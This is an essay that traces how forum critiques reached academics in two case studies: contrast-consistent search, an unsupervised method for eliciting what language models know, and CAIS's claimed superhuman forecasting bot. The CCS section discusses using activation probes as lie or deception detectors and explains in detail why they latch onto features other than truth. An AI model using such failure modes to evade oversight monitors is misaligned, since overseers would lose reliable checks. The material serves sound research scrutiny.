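This trouble would matter less if researchers could easily find and cite the original posts. One LessWrong user complained that the site had no tool for citing posts, although MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, offers a ready-made citation for each page. LessWrong could offer one in BibTeX, the format LaTeX uses for references. Another user suspected that the lack of such a tool partly explained why policy reports largely ignored forum research.

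A citation button would help only people who already have the post open, so other users thought that getting posts into Google Scholar mattered more. The pseudonymous writer Gwern had managed this for his own website by adding about ten metadata tags to each page, copied from a site that Google Scholar already listed. He wasn't sure which of them had worked. Monperrus, in *Accurate bibliographic metadata and google scholar*, notes that Google Scholar doesn't officially support many tags that websites use, including one of Gwern's that gives the address of the full text. The tags for title, author and date probably had the most effect.

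LessWrong's developers were open to the idea. One had nearly finished a feature that would turn posts into academic-looking PDFs, but hit a problem and shelved it. In the discussion of citations, someone with authority over the code offered to accept a citation tool if another person wrote it. Many authors post under usernames, which is a minor obstacle because a reference to "titotal" looks odd in a journal. Someone suggested telling authors that academics would be more likely to cite them if they used their real names.

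EA Forum users noticed that Google Scholar was already listing some posts, often with the wrong titles, and a search turned up about 48. One academic said that researchers had cited those posts and Google Scholar had picked them up from the reference lists. A user who worked in search optimization recommended adding metadata tags to every post. A developer had the code ready but worried that Google might treat so many non-academic pages as spam. The user was over 90% confident that Google would ignore any pages it didn't want, but had no source beyond ten years of experience.

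Even if a post appears in Google Scholar, a researcher may hesitate to cite it. In *How to cite LessWrong as an academic source*, a user working on AI and law wrote that alignment ideas often originate on the site even when mainstream authors don't cite it. A reply compared forum posts to doctors' case studies and company white papers, which academics cite for some purposes and not others. The comparison fits critiques fairly well. If a post shows that a test set contains duplicates, readers can check this directly, so it doesn't matter much where the post appeared. The venue matters more when a post relies on the author's judgement, because readers have to decide how far to trust someone they may never have heard of.

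### Whether the effort is worth it

David Krueger, an academic who works on AI safety, thought that researchers outside academia should put far more effort into writing for academics. In a forum post, he described telling several of them to publish at machine learning conferences. They answered that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and finally that they had no time. Krueger pointed out that they couldn't know who else might contribute. He half-seriously concluded that funders should pay only for work that outsiders can read.

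He also suggested, more cynically, that researchers who don't publish protect themselves from competition, because newcomers have to come to them and nobody more experienced is likely to show that their work is wrong. Other users found this implausible, since anyone can follow a link to a forum post, and posts are free and often easier to read than papers. They thought people avoided academic writing because it was tedious or actually wasn't worth the time.

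Byrnes made the case for not publishing. He argued that some researchers would get only half as much done if they had to get their results into conferences, or less if this changed what they chose to work on. He also thought that not everyone needed to publish, because academics who read the forums would spread the good ideas outside them. His own experience partly supported him. He had spent only two years in the field full-time and had published no peer-reviewed neuroscience papers, but he believed that many more neuroscientists knew his ideas than if he had put the same time into papers. Some researchers he contacted told him that he might be the first person, apart from their collaborators and the referees, to have read their papers closely.

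Manheim replied that Byrnes was unusually proactive and had a PhD, which many forum writers lack. He also thought people weighed the effort of writing a paper incorrectly. The writer does the work, but most of the benefit goes to other people, so writers who consider only their own interests will publish too little. Manheim also believed that some forum work would fail peer review because it repeated research its authors didn't know about.

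In a related argument on the EA Forum, one user claimed that a high-effort post gets roughly ten times as many readers as a paper that took the same effort. An academic replied that this was the wrong comparison, since people can write the paper and then link to it on the forum. The first user also thought hardly anyone relied on Google Scholar for serious research, but the academic did.

These arguments were mostly about new research, and they apply differently to critiques. Byrnes could let his ideas spread slowly through conversations, but a critique has to reach people while they are still deciding whether to rely on the claim. If the claim comes from an academic paper, the critique's most important readers are the researchers who might build on that paper, and a few of them may matter more than thousands of forum readers. Krueger's position therefore seems stronger for critiques of influential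 papers. For most other critiques, spending 100 hours converting a post into a paper is hard to justify when the flaw takes an afternoon to explain, and a short comment on arXiv or an email to the authors would be a better use of time.

Critiques of language model papers should also fit into academic publishing more easily than the average forum post because of their subject matter. The user who doubted the value of papers thought that very little forum work would fit easily into an existing scientific field. In *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner and colleagues sorted the alignment literature into five clusters, which *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) summarizes. The "foundational" cluster develops theoretical frameworks and may not clearly belong to any academic field. The "tool alignment" cluster, which covers critiques of language model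 papers, includes research on language models and how to interpret them, which machine learning conferences already publish.

### Citations of concepts and citations of critiques

No one seems to have published a count of how often academic papers cite LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. University blogs offer a rough comparison. Arrebola (2017), in *How do LSE blogs impact the academic sphere?*, reported that scholars were increasingly citing posts from the London School of Economics' blogs. The most cited was the Impact Blog, perhaps because its authors were more open to using non-traditional sources. Academics are evidently willing to cite blogs, though a university's name probably reassures them more than a forum username does.

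Papers can cite a forum post for very different reasons, so a total count of citations to the forums wouldn't be enough to show how far critiques travel. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* cites one Alignment Forum post, which explains the difference between outer and inner misalignment. Outer misalignment means that developers gave the system the wrong objective, and inner misalignment means that the system learned a different objective from the one they gave it. People can cite an explanation like this for years, whenever they need the term. They have a reason to cite a critique only when they discuss the claim it targets, and those who rely on that claim may prefer not to mention the critique.

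Searching reference lists for LessWrong's web address also misses forum work that has moved to arXiv. For example, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites Manheim and Garrabrant's eight-year-old paper on Goodhart's law under its arXiv number, although the idea began as a forum post. Such searches will miss more of the forums' influence as the forums move more of their work there.

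## Discovering latent knowledge: forum doubts that became a paper

A language model can output a wrong answer even when the right one can be recovered from its internal state. Training on internet text leads models to repeat common misconceptions, and training on human ratings favours answers that merely look right to the raters. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) claimed that a simple method could find what a model knows without training on any correct answers. The method uses the model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes a text.

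Alignment researchers were interested in the method because it needs no labels. If future AI systems know things that people can't check, nobody will be able to label their statements as true or false, but such a method might still work. According to a review posted on LessWrong in January 2024, OpenAI's alignment team was very excited about the paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky called it "Very Dignified Work!"

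### How the method works

The method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts from a list of yes-no questions. The researchers turn each question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" (x+) and one ending in "No" (x−), and record the model's activations for both. They then subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, and do the same for the "No" texts. This is meant to remove the difference between the two words, so that the main remaining difference within a pair is that one text is true and the other false.

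Next they train a probe, a small classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a number between 0 and 1. This number, p, is supposed to be the probability that the text is true. Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

[p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term is small only when at least one probability is close to zero. To answer a question, the researchers average p(x+) and 1 − p(x−) and treat a result above 0.5 as "Yes".

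Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. Excluding one model that had already been trained on most of the datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. The result most relevant to lie detection came when the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Direct answers from UnifiedQA, a model trained for question answering, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% accuracy, while CCS stayed above 82%.

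### A wrong feature with a low loss

The loss contains nothing specific to truth. Suppose a probe has learned to detect whether a question is about animals, and gives these numbers for four invented questions:

| Question | Correct answer | p(x+) | p(x−) | Loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.0005 | Yes |
| Are cats reptiles? | No | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.0005 | Yes |
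| Is 2 + 2 = 4? | Yes | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.0005 | No |
| Is 2 + 2 = 5? | No | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.0005 | No |

In the first row, the first term is (0.97 − 0.98)² = 0.0001 and the second is 0.02² = 0.0004. The probe gets half the answers right, no better than chance, but a probe that had learned the truth with the same confidence would have the same loss. A probe that gave 0.4 for every text would have a loss of 0.2, the lowest possible for a probe that gives every text the same value.

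The case for CCS therefore rested on the assumption that few features inside a language model behave as consistently as truth does. Burns discussed this assumption in a companion forum post, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022). He acknowledged that the method might find a different "truth-like" feature in a future model, but he expected that there would be only a few candidates and that people could tell them apart. The January 2024 reviewer noted that the paper itself didn't discuss this problem, so people who read only the paper would have missed the caveat.

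### What the forum critics found

Robert Huben published his reservations on his own blog and on the forums the month the paper came out. He ran no experiments. He pointed out that 71% accuracy leaves 29% of the answers wrong, and that the misleading prompts had fooled only one of the six models, so the results showed little about how well CCS would work when the other models gave wrong answers. He also doubted that there would be only a few truth-like features, because language models are good at role-play. A model might have hundreds of features that each track what some kind of person believes, and each set of beliefs could be as consistent as the truth.

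Huben also suspected that subtracting the averages might not fully remove the difference between "Yes" and "No", and he emailed Burns about it. Burns replied that in practice the method seemed to work rather than find odd features of this sort, which satisfied Huben. The reply was reasonable given the accuracy figures, but a year later researchers at DeepMind found a feature, built partly from the "Yes" and "No" endings, that the subtraction did not remove.

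In March 2023 Fabien Roger tested CCS in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. He used UnifiedQA and an older language model, GPT-J, on datasets where a probe trained on the correct answers reached at least 90% accuracy. In one result that favoured the method, a single CCS probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well as separate probes for each, so CCS was finding something the datasets had in common.

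Roger also found that probes with random weights and no training averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easy datasets, partly because of how probes were scored. The CCS loss can't distinguish a probe that gets every answer right from one that gets every answer wrong, so Burns and colleagues had scored each probe's answers both as given and reversed, and kept the better result, which can't be below 50%. Roger recommended comparing CCS with random probes in future, since comparing it with random guessing made it look better than it was.

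He also trained a probe, then a second one that couldn't use the direction the first had found, and continued like this for 20 rounds. Accuracy hardly fell. On UnifiedQA, the first probe got 92% and the second 91%. He concluded that there were at least 20 candidates for the model's "beliefs", and that picking out the right one would take much more information than Burns had hoped. On questions the probe hadn't trained on, the loss was sometimes higher than the 0.2 that a constant guess would get, because the probe often gave both "Yes" and "No" a high probability of being true, or both a low one. GPT-J's results got much worse when he added a phrase such as "That's right!" to the end of each text.

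One of the CCS authors replied at length in the comments and agreed with most of this, including the need for a random baseline. But they thought Roger had undersold the method, since going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the error rate to a fifth. They also disagreed about the 20 probes. If true and false texts form two well-separated clusters, many different planes can separate them. In a toy case where every true text sits at (1, 1, 1) and every false one at (−1, −1, −1), each coordinate classifies the texts perfectly, but all three give the same answers. The 20 probes might likewise all be detecting one feature. To settle this, someone would have to check whether the probes disagree about particular questions, and Roger had reported only their accuracy.

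This exchange also led to a correction in the paper. Its first figure showed the probe's "Yes" probabilities in two neat groups, and Roger had learned from Burns that these came from the training data. The author who replied called this a good catch and promised to say so in the arXiv version. The caption now specifies the "train split". The acknowledgements don't name Roger, so a reader would have to find the forum thread to learn that he raised the issue. The correction is small, since the main claim and its accuracy numbers didn't depend on that figure.

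Scott Emmons's critique, from May 2023, used evidence already in the paper instead of a new experiment. He argued that CCS owed almost all of its accuracy to the pairs of "Yes" and "No" texts and very little to the loss. Burns and colleagues had also applied principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the direction in which data vary most, to the differences between the two texts in each pair. PCA reached 70.1% accuracy, against 71.2% for CCS, although it does not require probabilities to add up to one. Emmons said that other researchers kept explaining CCS to him by its loss function and almost never mentioned the pairs.

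Some readers found this point the most damaging. In a January 2025 review of Emmons's post, one LessWrong user wrote that most of the method's appeal had been the hope of writing the properties of truth into a loss function, and that the post had done the most to dampen that hope.

A further forum post, *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023), showed that CCS can fail when a dataset has unequal numbers of true and false answers. The original experiments had not revealed this because they all used balanced datasets. Balancing a dataset requires someone to know the answers, at least roughly, and CCS was supposed to make that unnecessary.

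### DeepMind's proof and experiments

In December 2023, a year after the original paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues argued in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that CCS doesn't discover knowledge. Five of the six authors worked at Google DeepMind, including Rohin Shah of the Alignment Newsletter. The sixth, Johannes Gasteiger, was at Google Research. The group had wanted to use CCS in a deception detector that would compare a model's output with its knowledge, and had spent a long time trying to get CCS to work.

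Their first theorem generalizes the animal example. For any yes-no property h of the questions, with a value of 1 or 0, the probe with p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h has a loss of zero. The first term of the loss is (h − h)², and the second is zero because one of the two probabilities is always zero.

The second theorem covers imperfect probes and uses a slightly corrected loss that treats high and low probabilities alike. For any probe that CCS finds and any set of answers you choose, another probe gives those answers with an identical loss. It replaces both of the original probe's probabilities with one minus their value wherever the original answer differs from yours, which flips the answer without changing the loss.

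Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that their theorems show only that such probes exist, not that a simple linear probe can represent them or that training would find them. The loss gives no reason to expect a probe to find knowledge, so any case for CCS has to come from experiments.

They ran several experiments, mostly on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, and trained each kind of probe from 50 random starting points. In the simplest experiment, they randomly added the word "Banana" to half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the other half. Before the change, the probes could distinguish positive reviews from negative ones. Afterwards, their accuracy on this task dropped to chance, and many of the CCS probes instead identified which word the prompt contained with 100% accuracy. PCA and another standard clustering method failed in the same way.

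Real datasets don't have the word "banana" inserted at random, so the group tried a more natural test. They inserted a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, again at random, and the probes learned to predict Alice's opinion of the film instead of the reviewer's. In a third test, the prompt only described how Alice sorted texts by topic. She sorted them correctly, except that she always gave the wrong answer about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes also got the companies wrong, but PCA and the clustering method mostly didn't.

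The last change added instructions to read each question literally, rather than a distraction. It made the probes more accurate on a set of questions designed to catch common misconceptions. A method that detected what the model knew shouldn't depend on such instructions, and without the correct answers nobody could tell which prompt to use.

The Alice experiments support Huben's worry about role-play, though not conclusively. Farquhar and colleagues noted that the probe might have learned only whether the word Alice used matched the word at the end of the text, which requires no model of her beliefs. They also tried to show that CCS probes could track the mistaken beliefs that go with a political position, but the probes were inconsistent and had low accuracy.

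Farquhar and colleagues announced the paper in a forum post that gave their credences, which the paper doesn't contain. They were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to be directly helpful for alignment, and 70% confident that the same was true of the wider family of methods that look for knowledge by its consistency. Although the political experiment had failed, most of them were still 90–95% confident that CCS could pick up other people's beliefs, while one was 75% confident. Someone who read only the paper wouldn't learn that they were much less sure about future methods than about CCS.

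A reader was then puzzled by the banana experiment, because both texts in a pair contain the same word, so a probe that detected only "Banana" would give both the same probability and have a high loss. One author explained that the probe had learned a combination of whether the text contained "Banana" and whether it ended in the positive or negative label. Subtracting the averages removes the label but leaves the combination. The reader thought it would be shocking if models generally stored such combinations. The author replied that the general version was speculation, and that the plots supporting this explanation weren't in the paper. The theorem implies such a probe, but most readers would need the comment thread to see why the experiment worked.

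### Credit to the forums

Farquhar and colleagues credited the forum critics unusually well. They cited the posts by Huben, Roger and Emmons, as well as Burns's companion post. They credited Huben with the idea that role-play creates many truth-like features, Roger with the random baseline and the multiple probes, and Emmons with the comparison to PCA, which the new experiments largely confirmed. They also thanked Roger and Burns for comments on drafts. They didn't cite the post on unbalanced datasets.

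The paper still went beyond the posts. Its theorems and distraction experiments were new, and its authors had their own frustrating experience with CCS to draw on. They also cited a July 2023 academic critique by Levinstein and Herrmann, which had found that CCS learned features unrelated to truth. Some of these doubts would probably have reached the literature without the forums. But this is one of the clearer cases of indirect reach, because the paper's readers see the forum arguments cited under their authors' names.

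### How far the claim and the critiques went

A Twitter thread summarized the claim, and Burns gave a podcast interview about it. A press article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, *A new AI lie detector can reveal its “inner thoughts”*, quotes praise from Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI. It reports that Leike offered Burns a job because of the paper, and that Burns turned it down until Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appealed to him personally. I found no press articles about the critiques.

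Roger's post appeared in a weekly summary of the forums in March 2023. The DeepMind group's forum post got more exposure. LessWrong's moderators curated it, and it also came out as a podcast narration. The moderator who announced the curation knew dozens of people who had wanted to start research on CCS or similar methods. Vikrant Varma, one of the paper's lead authors, discussed the work on the podcast AXRP in April 2024, and the episode's LessWrong page links to Roger's post. He also presented the work in a recorded talk, *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Varma, 2024).

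| | Claim: Burns and colleagues | Forum critiques | Paper: Farquhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 thread, views not found (October 2026) | not found (October 2026) | not found (October 2026) |
| Press | 1 article (October 2026) | not found (October 2026) | not found (October 2026) |
| Newsletters and podcasts | 1 interview (October 2026) | 1 weekly summary, 1 podcast page (October 2026) | 1 narration, 1 interview (October 2026) |
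| Discussion sites | not found (October 2026) | not found (October 2026) | not found (October 2026) |
| Citations | total not found; 4 of 4 sampled papers (October 2026) | total not found; at least 1 of 4 (October 2026) | total not found; at least 2 of 4 (October 2026) |
| Changes to the original | caption of first figure (October 2026) | not found (October 2026) | not found (October 2026) |

The sample is four papers published between December 2023 and March 2026 that cite the claim. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which introduces models trained to make systematic errors, includes Emmons's forum post and its web address in the references. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) repeats the argument that the most prominent feature left after the subtraction may not be knowledge, and proposes a different way to prepare the activations.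 A 2026 study from Anthropic's fellowship programme cites the DeepMind paper for the same argument.

The fourth paper, by Schouten and Bloem (2025), is more favourable to CCS. Its abstract calls the method promising but only partly understood, and mentions no critique. Schouten and Bloem rewrote the training problem so that a computer can solve it exactly, and got similar accuracy.

At least three of the four papers mention a critique, but all four are about finding knowledge inside models, so their authors had good reason to read the follow-up work. The share is probably much lower among papers that cite CCS only in passing, as an example of what researchers can learn from a model's activations. Even in this favourable sample, only one paper clearly cites a forum post. The DeepMind paper, which is easy to find through an academic search, did more to spread the critiques.

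### The method in 2025 and 2026

Few alignment researchers now seem to expect the original version of CCS to reveal what a model believes, but researchers haven't given up on the goal. Burns and Leike co-wrote a June 2025 paper on getting answers from language models without labels, according to the bibliography site dblp. CCS has become a standard baseline for new techniques.

*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, tested CCS in this role. The researchers compared it with PCA, several ways of prompting the model, probes trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones, and the random probes that Roger had asked for three years earlier. They used two Llama models under three conditions that they expected to occur in practice. Roger, by then at Anthropic, was a co-author.

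The first condition was a prominent feature other than truth, as in the DeepMind experiments. Given statements about politics, most methods sorted them by political leaning, even though the prompt clearly asked which were true. The second was an unbalanced dataset, the problem the forum post had raised in 2023. The task was to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones, and the training data contained few or no malicious examples. The unsupervised methods did poorly even with equal numbers of each, and often did worse when the numbers were unequal.

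The third condition, which was new to this dispute, mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. The researchers hoped the opinions would get middling scores, but many methods scored them at least as confidently as the maths problems.

No method worked reliably under all three conditions. Averaging many probes and combining the CCS loss with labelled easy questions each helped in only some tests. Canavan and colleagues were especially worried about failures that nobody notices. People would use these methods where they have no correct answers to check against, such as when detecting an AI system that breaks the law in ways humans can't see. A probe that had learned the wrong feature might then seem to work until it failed catastrophically.

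## Claims of superhuman AI forecasting and the reply on LessWrong

In 2024, four groups of researchers reported that language models could predict events about as well as people, or better. The boldest claim came in September from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the nonprofit led by Dan Hendrycks. It launched FiveThirtyNine, a free website where anyone could type a question about the future and get a probability. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) called it "a superhuman AI forecasting bot". They titled the technical report *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters* and presented it as a response to the election forecaster Nate Silver, who had said superhuman AI forecasting was 15 or 20 years away.

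FiveThirtyNine was OpenAI's GPT-4o with a search engine and a prompt that told it to act as a superhuman forecaster, search for news and opinion articles, and summarise the key facts. The model then listed reasons the event might or might not happen, weighed them, and corrected for the news media's bias toward negative and sensational stories. Finally, it checked its first estimate and gave a probability.

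Phan and colleagues tested the bot on 177 questions from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts into a crowd forecast. The answers were already known, so the test depended on hiding them from the bot. GPT-4o's training data supposedly ended in October 2023, and the team restricted the bot's searches to articles published before a set date. FiveThirtyNine scored 87.7% accuracy, plus or minus 1.4 points, and the Metaculus crowd scored 87.0%, a difference within the margin of error, so the bot tied the crowd at best. The team called the bot "superhuman" by arguing that crowds forecast better than nearly any individual, so a bot that matches a crowd must do so too.

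### How the claim spread

Hendrycks announced the bot on X and said that AI forecasters would soon automate most prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The thread had more than 500,000 views within two days. The economics blog Marginal Revolution shared his announcement without comment in *AI prediction markets* (2024). The technology news site The Decoder covered it in *CAIS claims their AI forecaster "FiveThirtyNine" beats human experts*, which listed weaknesses that CAIS had disclosed but quoted no outside critics.

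The earlier papers had spread in similar ways. Ethan Mollick, a professor with over 200,000 followers on X, tweeted about one that claimed a group of language models rivalled a human crowd. Marginal Revolution posted the title and abstract of another, and a reader commented that people are so bad at forecasting that it was "no surprise" AI could match them.

X suits such claims better than it suits replies to them. Because the claim fits into one sentence, Hendrycks's followers could understand it from his announcement in their feeds and reshare it without leaving the site. The public view count also makes a popular post look important to readers who can't judge its content.

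A critic who posts a link on X has to persuade people to leave the site and read a long argument. Many users also believe that X shows posts with outside links to fewer people. Even if it doesn't, a link in a reply mainly reaches people who open the thread, and many others see only the announcement.

### FutureSearch's four objections

nikos, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2024) replied on LessWrong with *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, four days after the date on CAIS's announcement. They worked for FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, and opened with a conflict-of-interest notice. They wrote that much of their work would be obsolete if a simple prompt around a language model could forecast at a superhuman level.

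Most of the argument uses Brier scores. A forecaster's Brier score on a yes-no question is (p − y)², where p is the probability the forecaster gives to "yes" and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always saying 50% scores 0.25.

Schoenegger and colleagues, whose paper Mollick had tweeted about, took the median forecast of 12 language models on 31 questions. FutureSearch considered this far too few questions to show which of two forecasters is better. Nine of the 12 models also had no internet access, so the median would usually miss recent news. The paper counted two forecasters as equivalent if their Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081. The human crowd scored 0.19, so by this standard it was also equivalent to someone who always said 50%. The standard would even treat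 "superforecasters", the unusually accurate amateurs made famous by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of the paper's authors, as equivalent to forecasters in general. In figures FutureSearch cited, the superforecasters' combined forecasts scored 0.146, against 0.195 for all participants in the same project.

FutureSearch thought the paper by Halawi and colleagues was by far the best of the four, and objected mainly to how it presented the results. According to the abstract, the system "nears the crowd aggregate" and sometimes surpasses it. The system's average Brier score was 0.179 and the crowd's was 0.149, a gap of 0.03, although the paper itself called a gap of 0.02 large. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/11/24* (2024) explained to its subscribers why Halawi and colleagues looked beyond the average. They argued that people can choose which questions to forecast, whereas the system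 had to answer all of them. That is a fair point about the comparison, but the average result is still not close to human level.

Hsieh and colleagues compared their system with the betting site Manifold on questions due to be settled within two weeks. FutureSearch suspected that few people had bet on many of them, which would make the human forecasts easy to beat. The human forecasts came from 15 April 2024, while the system made its forecasts later, using Google's unreliable date filter. In the paper's sample of its reasoning, the system failed to find relevant data and invented the historical rates it used in its calculations.

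FutureSearch's objections to the CAIS paper drew heavily on work that other people had done in the preceding days. One was that the bot beat the crowd only after the researchers had adjusted its probabilities. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of the field by the Metaculus team, reports that the bot scored 0.0999 before the adjustment and 0.0934 after it, while the crowd scored 0.0952 without any adjustment. The method, called Platt scaling, fits a curve that makes a forecaster's probabilities more or less extreme. It is a legitimate way to improve a bot, but it might have improved the crowd's forecasts too.

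FutureSearch still concluded that AI could already outperform average or even experienced human forecasters. But it thought there was very little chance that any AI system working on its own came close to the crowd or to the top 2% of Metaculus users.

### How the answers could leak into the test

CAIS had also posted its announcement on LessWrong, as *AI forecasting bots incoming*, and the comments contain much of the evidence about leakage. One of CAIS's example questions was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. Habryka, LessWrong's lead developer, searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran" and limited the results to pages from before October 2023. The first result was dated August 2022 but included updates from 19 April 2024. He later found that CAIS's code checked for the date an article was last updated, but he doubted that websites reported this date reliably.

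The writer Gwern pointed out that even pages nobody had edited could reveal the outcome. After an event, articles that predicted it attract more readers and rank higher in searches, while wrong predictions become harder to find. A bot that reads the top results therefore sees articles selected with hindsight.

Danny Halawi, lead author of the paper FutureSearch liked best, ran CAIS's code on 324 new questions, all opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141. He also found that GPT-4o had information that Mike Johnson became speaker of the US House of Representatives in late October 2023, the subject of a question in the Metaculus dataset. Halawi had built a competing system, so he also had a stake in the result, and one commenter wanted someone else to check such a bad result before trusting it. But his test and the leakage findings all counted against CAIS's claim,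 and none of them depended on trusting FutureSearch.

Other people simply asked the bot questions. One LessWrong user got a 35% chance that Iran would have a nuclear weapon before 2030 and 30% for before 2040. The second figure shouldn't be lower than the first, because a weapon Iran had before 2030 would also count as one before 2040. Another user replied to the first that later events, such as tighter nuclear regulation or peace in the 2030s, might lower the chance. titotal, who would later criticize AI 2027's timelines, ran a longer test of this kind, mostly leaving aside the dispute over leakage. Two weeks before Jimmy Carter's hundredth birthday, the bot gave him a 35% chance of reaching it, while Manifold had 95%. Such examples are easy for outside readers to understand, but a few dozen hand-picked questions can't measure average accuracy. An archived copy of the LessWrong post linking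 to titotal's test had no comments.

### What CAIS changed and how it defended itself

In CAIS's announcement, Phan and colleagues defended the word "superhuman". They used it to mean that the bot was about as accurate as a crowd, and compared this to calling image classifiers superhuman on a standard test even though specially altered pictures can fool them. They acknowledged that the bot did poorly on very recent events and sometimes gave inconsistent probabilities. Their defence answers people who caught the bot in a silly mistake, but not Halawi, who found that the bot was well below crowd level on average.

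The LessWrong version of the announcement is slightly more cautious. It introduces FiveThirtyNine as "an AI forecasting bot" and says it is superhuman "in a similar sense" to a crowd. A 30 June 2026 copy of the version on CAIS's website still says "superhuman" without qualification in the same places and has no correction notice.

Some commenters were angry that Hendrycks had left the thread on X up after the first criticisms. Another replied that researchers should have more than a day to investigate and respond, and that a retraction would be appropriate if he turned out to be wrong. That was sensible in September 2024, but it doesn't explain why the page was still unchanged almost two years later. A member of the Metaculus team invited Hendrycks to enter the bot in a live tournament, where the answers can't leak because they don't exist yet, and offered to pay for its use of the model.

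FutureSearch corrected its post twice. It had misread the CAIS paper as comparing the bot with the average of five random users, and removed this claim on the day of publication after Neel Nanda questioned it. Four days later it clarified that some of the models in the first paper did have internet access. A reader also objected that beating the crowd was an unfairly high bar for "superhuman", since most people can't do it. FutureSearch answered that the comparison came from the papers themselves.

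### The critique outside LessWrong

The most useful outside coverage came on 16 September in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024), a newsletter issue on forecasting by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. It gave readers both the claim and the critique. Alexander linked to the FutureSearch post, quoted its conclusion and added his own experiments. In these, the bot gave Próspera, a small settlement in Honduras, a 35% chance of having at least 1,000 residents in 2027 and the same chance of having 100,000 in 2028. Alexander also praised CAIS for letting the public use the bot for free.

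An audio edition followed a month later on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast. Another podcast, We Are Not Saved, relayed Alexander's verdict on FiveThirtyNine, bringing some of the doubts to listeners one step further from the forum. The Nonlinear Library also narrated nikos's post in full, including the conflict-of-interest notice. By February 2026 the post had 182 karma, well above the minimum for LessWrong's own podcast feed.

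In *You might have seen this coming*, a thread on the discussion site MetaFilter, chavenet (2024) linked to the post and quoted its remark about invented historical rates. That remark was about the paper by Hsieh and colleagues, so readers who didn't follow the link learned nothing about the CAIS bot. The thread got eight comments. One person had expected an article about weather forecasting, and another took the post as evidence that language models are useless outside language, which FutureSearch hadn't argued. A third thought the conflict-of-interest notice gave "the whole story". Disclosing the conflict was right, but it also gave readers a reason to dismiss the argument without checking it.

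| | Claim: CAIS's FiveThirtyNine | Critique: FutureSearch's post |
|---|---|---|
| X | over 500,000 views, main thread (September 2024) | not found (October 2026) |
| Press | 1 article (October 2026) | not found (October 2026) |
| Newsletters and podcasts | 1 newsletter, 1 blog, 2 podcasts (October 2026) | 1 newsletter, 2 podcasts (October 2026) |
| Discussion sites | 1 Manifold market (September 2024) | 1 MetaFilter thread, 8 comments (September 2024) |
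| Citations | total not found; at least 1 (October 2026) | total not found; at least 1 (October 2026) |
| Changes to the original | none found (June 2026) | 2 corrections (September 2024) |

The Manifold market asked whether anyone would find substantive problems with CAIS's claim before 2025, and traders soon became confident that the answer was yes. Halawi posted his results on X, so some people there saw a rebuttal. His thread isn't in the table because it came out before the FutureSearch post and so doesn't link to it.

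### What an academic paper added

The one citation in each column comes from the same preprint, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025). It cites the FutureSearch post under its authors' real names with its LessWrong address, along with Gwern's comment about search rankings and Halawi's thread on X. This credit is unusually thorough, since an academic could easily have repeated Gwern's point without citing the comment. But the main text cites FutureSearch only for the general points that forecasters already partly knew about these problems and that a forecasting system needs up-to-date information. An outside reader would have to follow the link to learn, for example, that a crowd's forecasts and a constant forecast of 50% counted as equal by one paper's standard.

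Paleka and colleagues also describe problems that FutureSearch hadn't. One is that the choice of questions can reveal the answers. This affects even Halawi's paper, which FutureSearch had singled out for its quality. Its dataset contained only questions settled by January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could be settled so early only if the answer was "yes". At least 3.8% of the questions in the dataset were settled early in this way.

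They also tested how reliable a model's training cutoff is. GPT-4o normally responded that it had no information about a November 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When the researchers told it that its knowledge extended to November, it gave the correct date. They acknowledged that the answer might have been a guess, because newspapers in October had discussed a visit.

Another problem is that a model may match the crowd by copying human forecasts of the same questions found online. A bot can also top a ranking through a lucky gamble. If many questions depend on who wins an election, a bot that assumes one result will do extremely well half the time, and a bot that gives its actual probability estimates will rarely come first.

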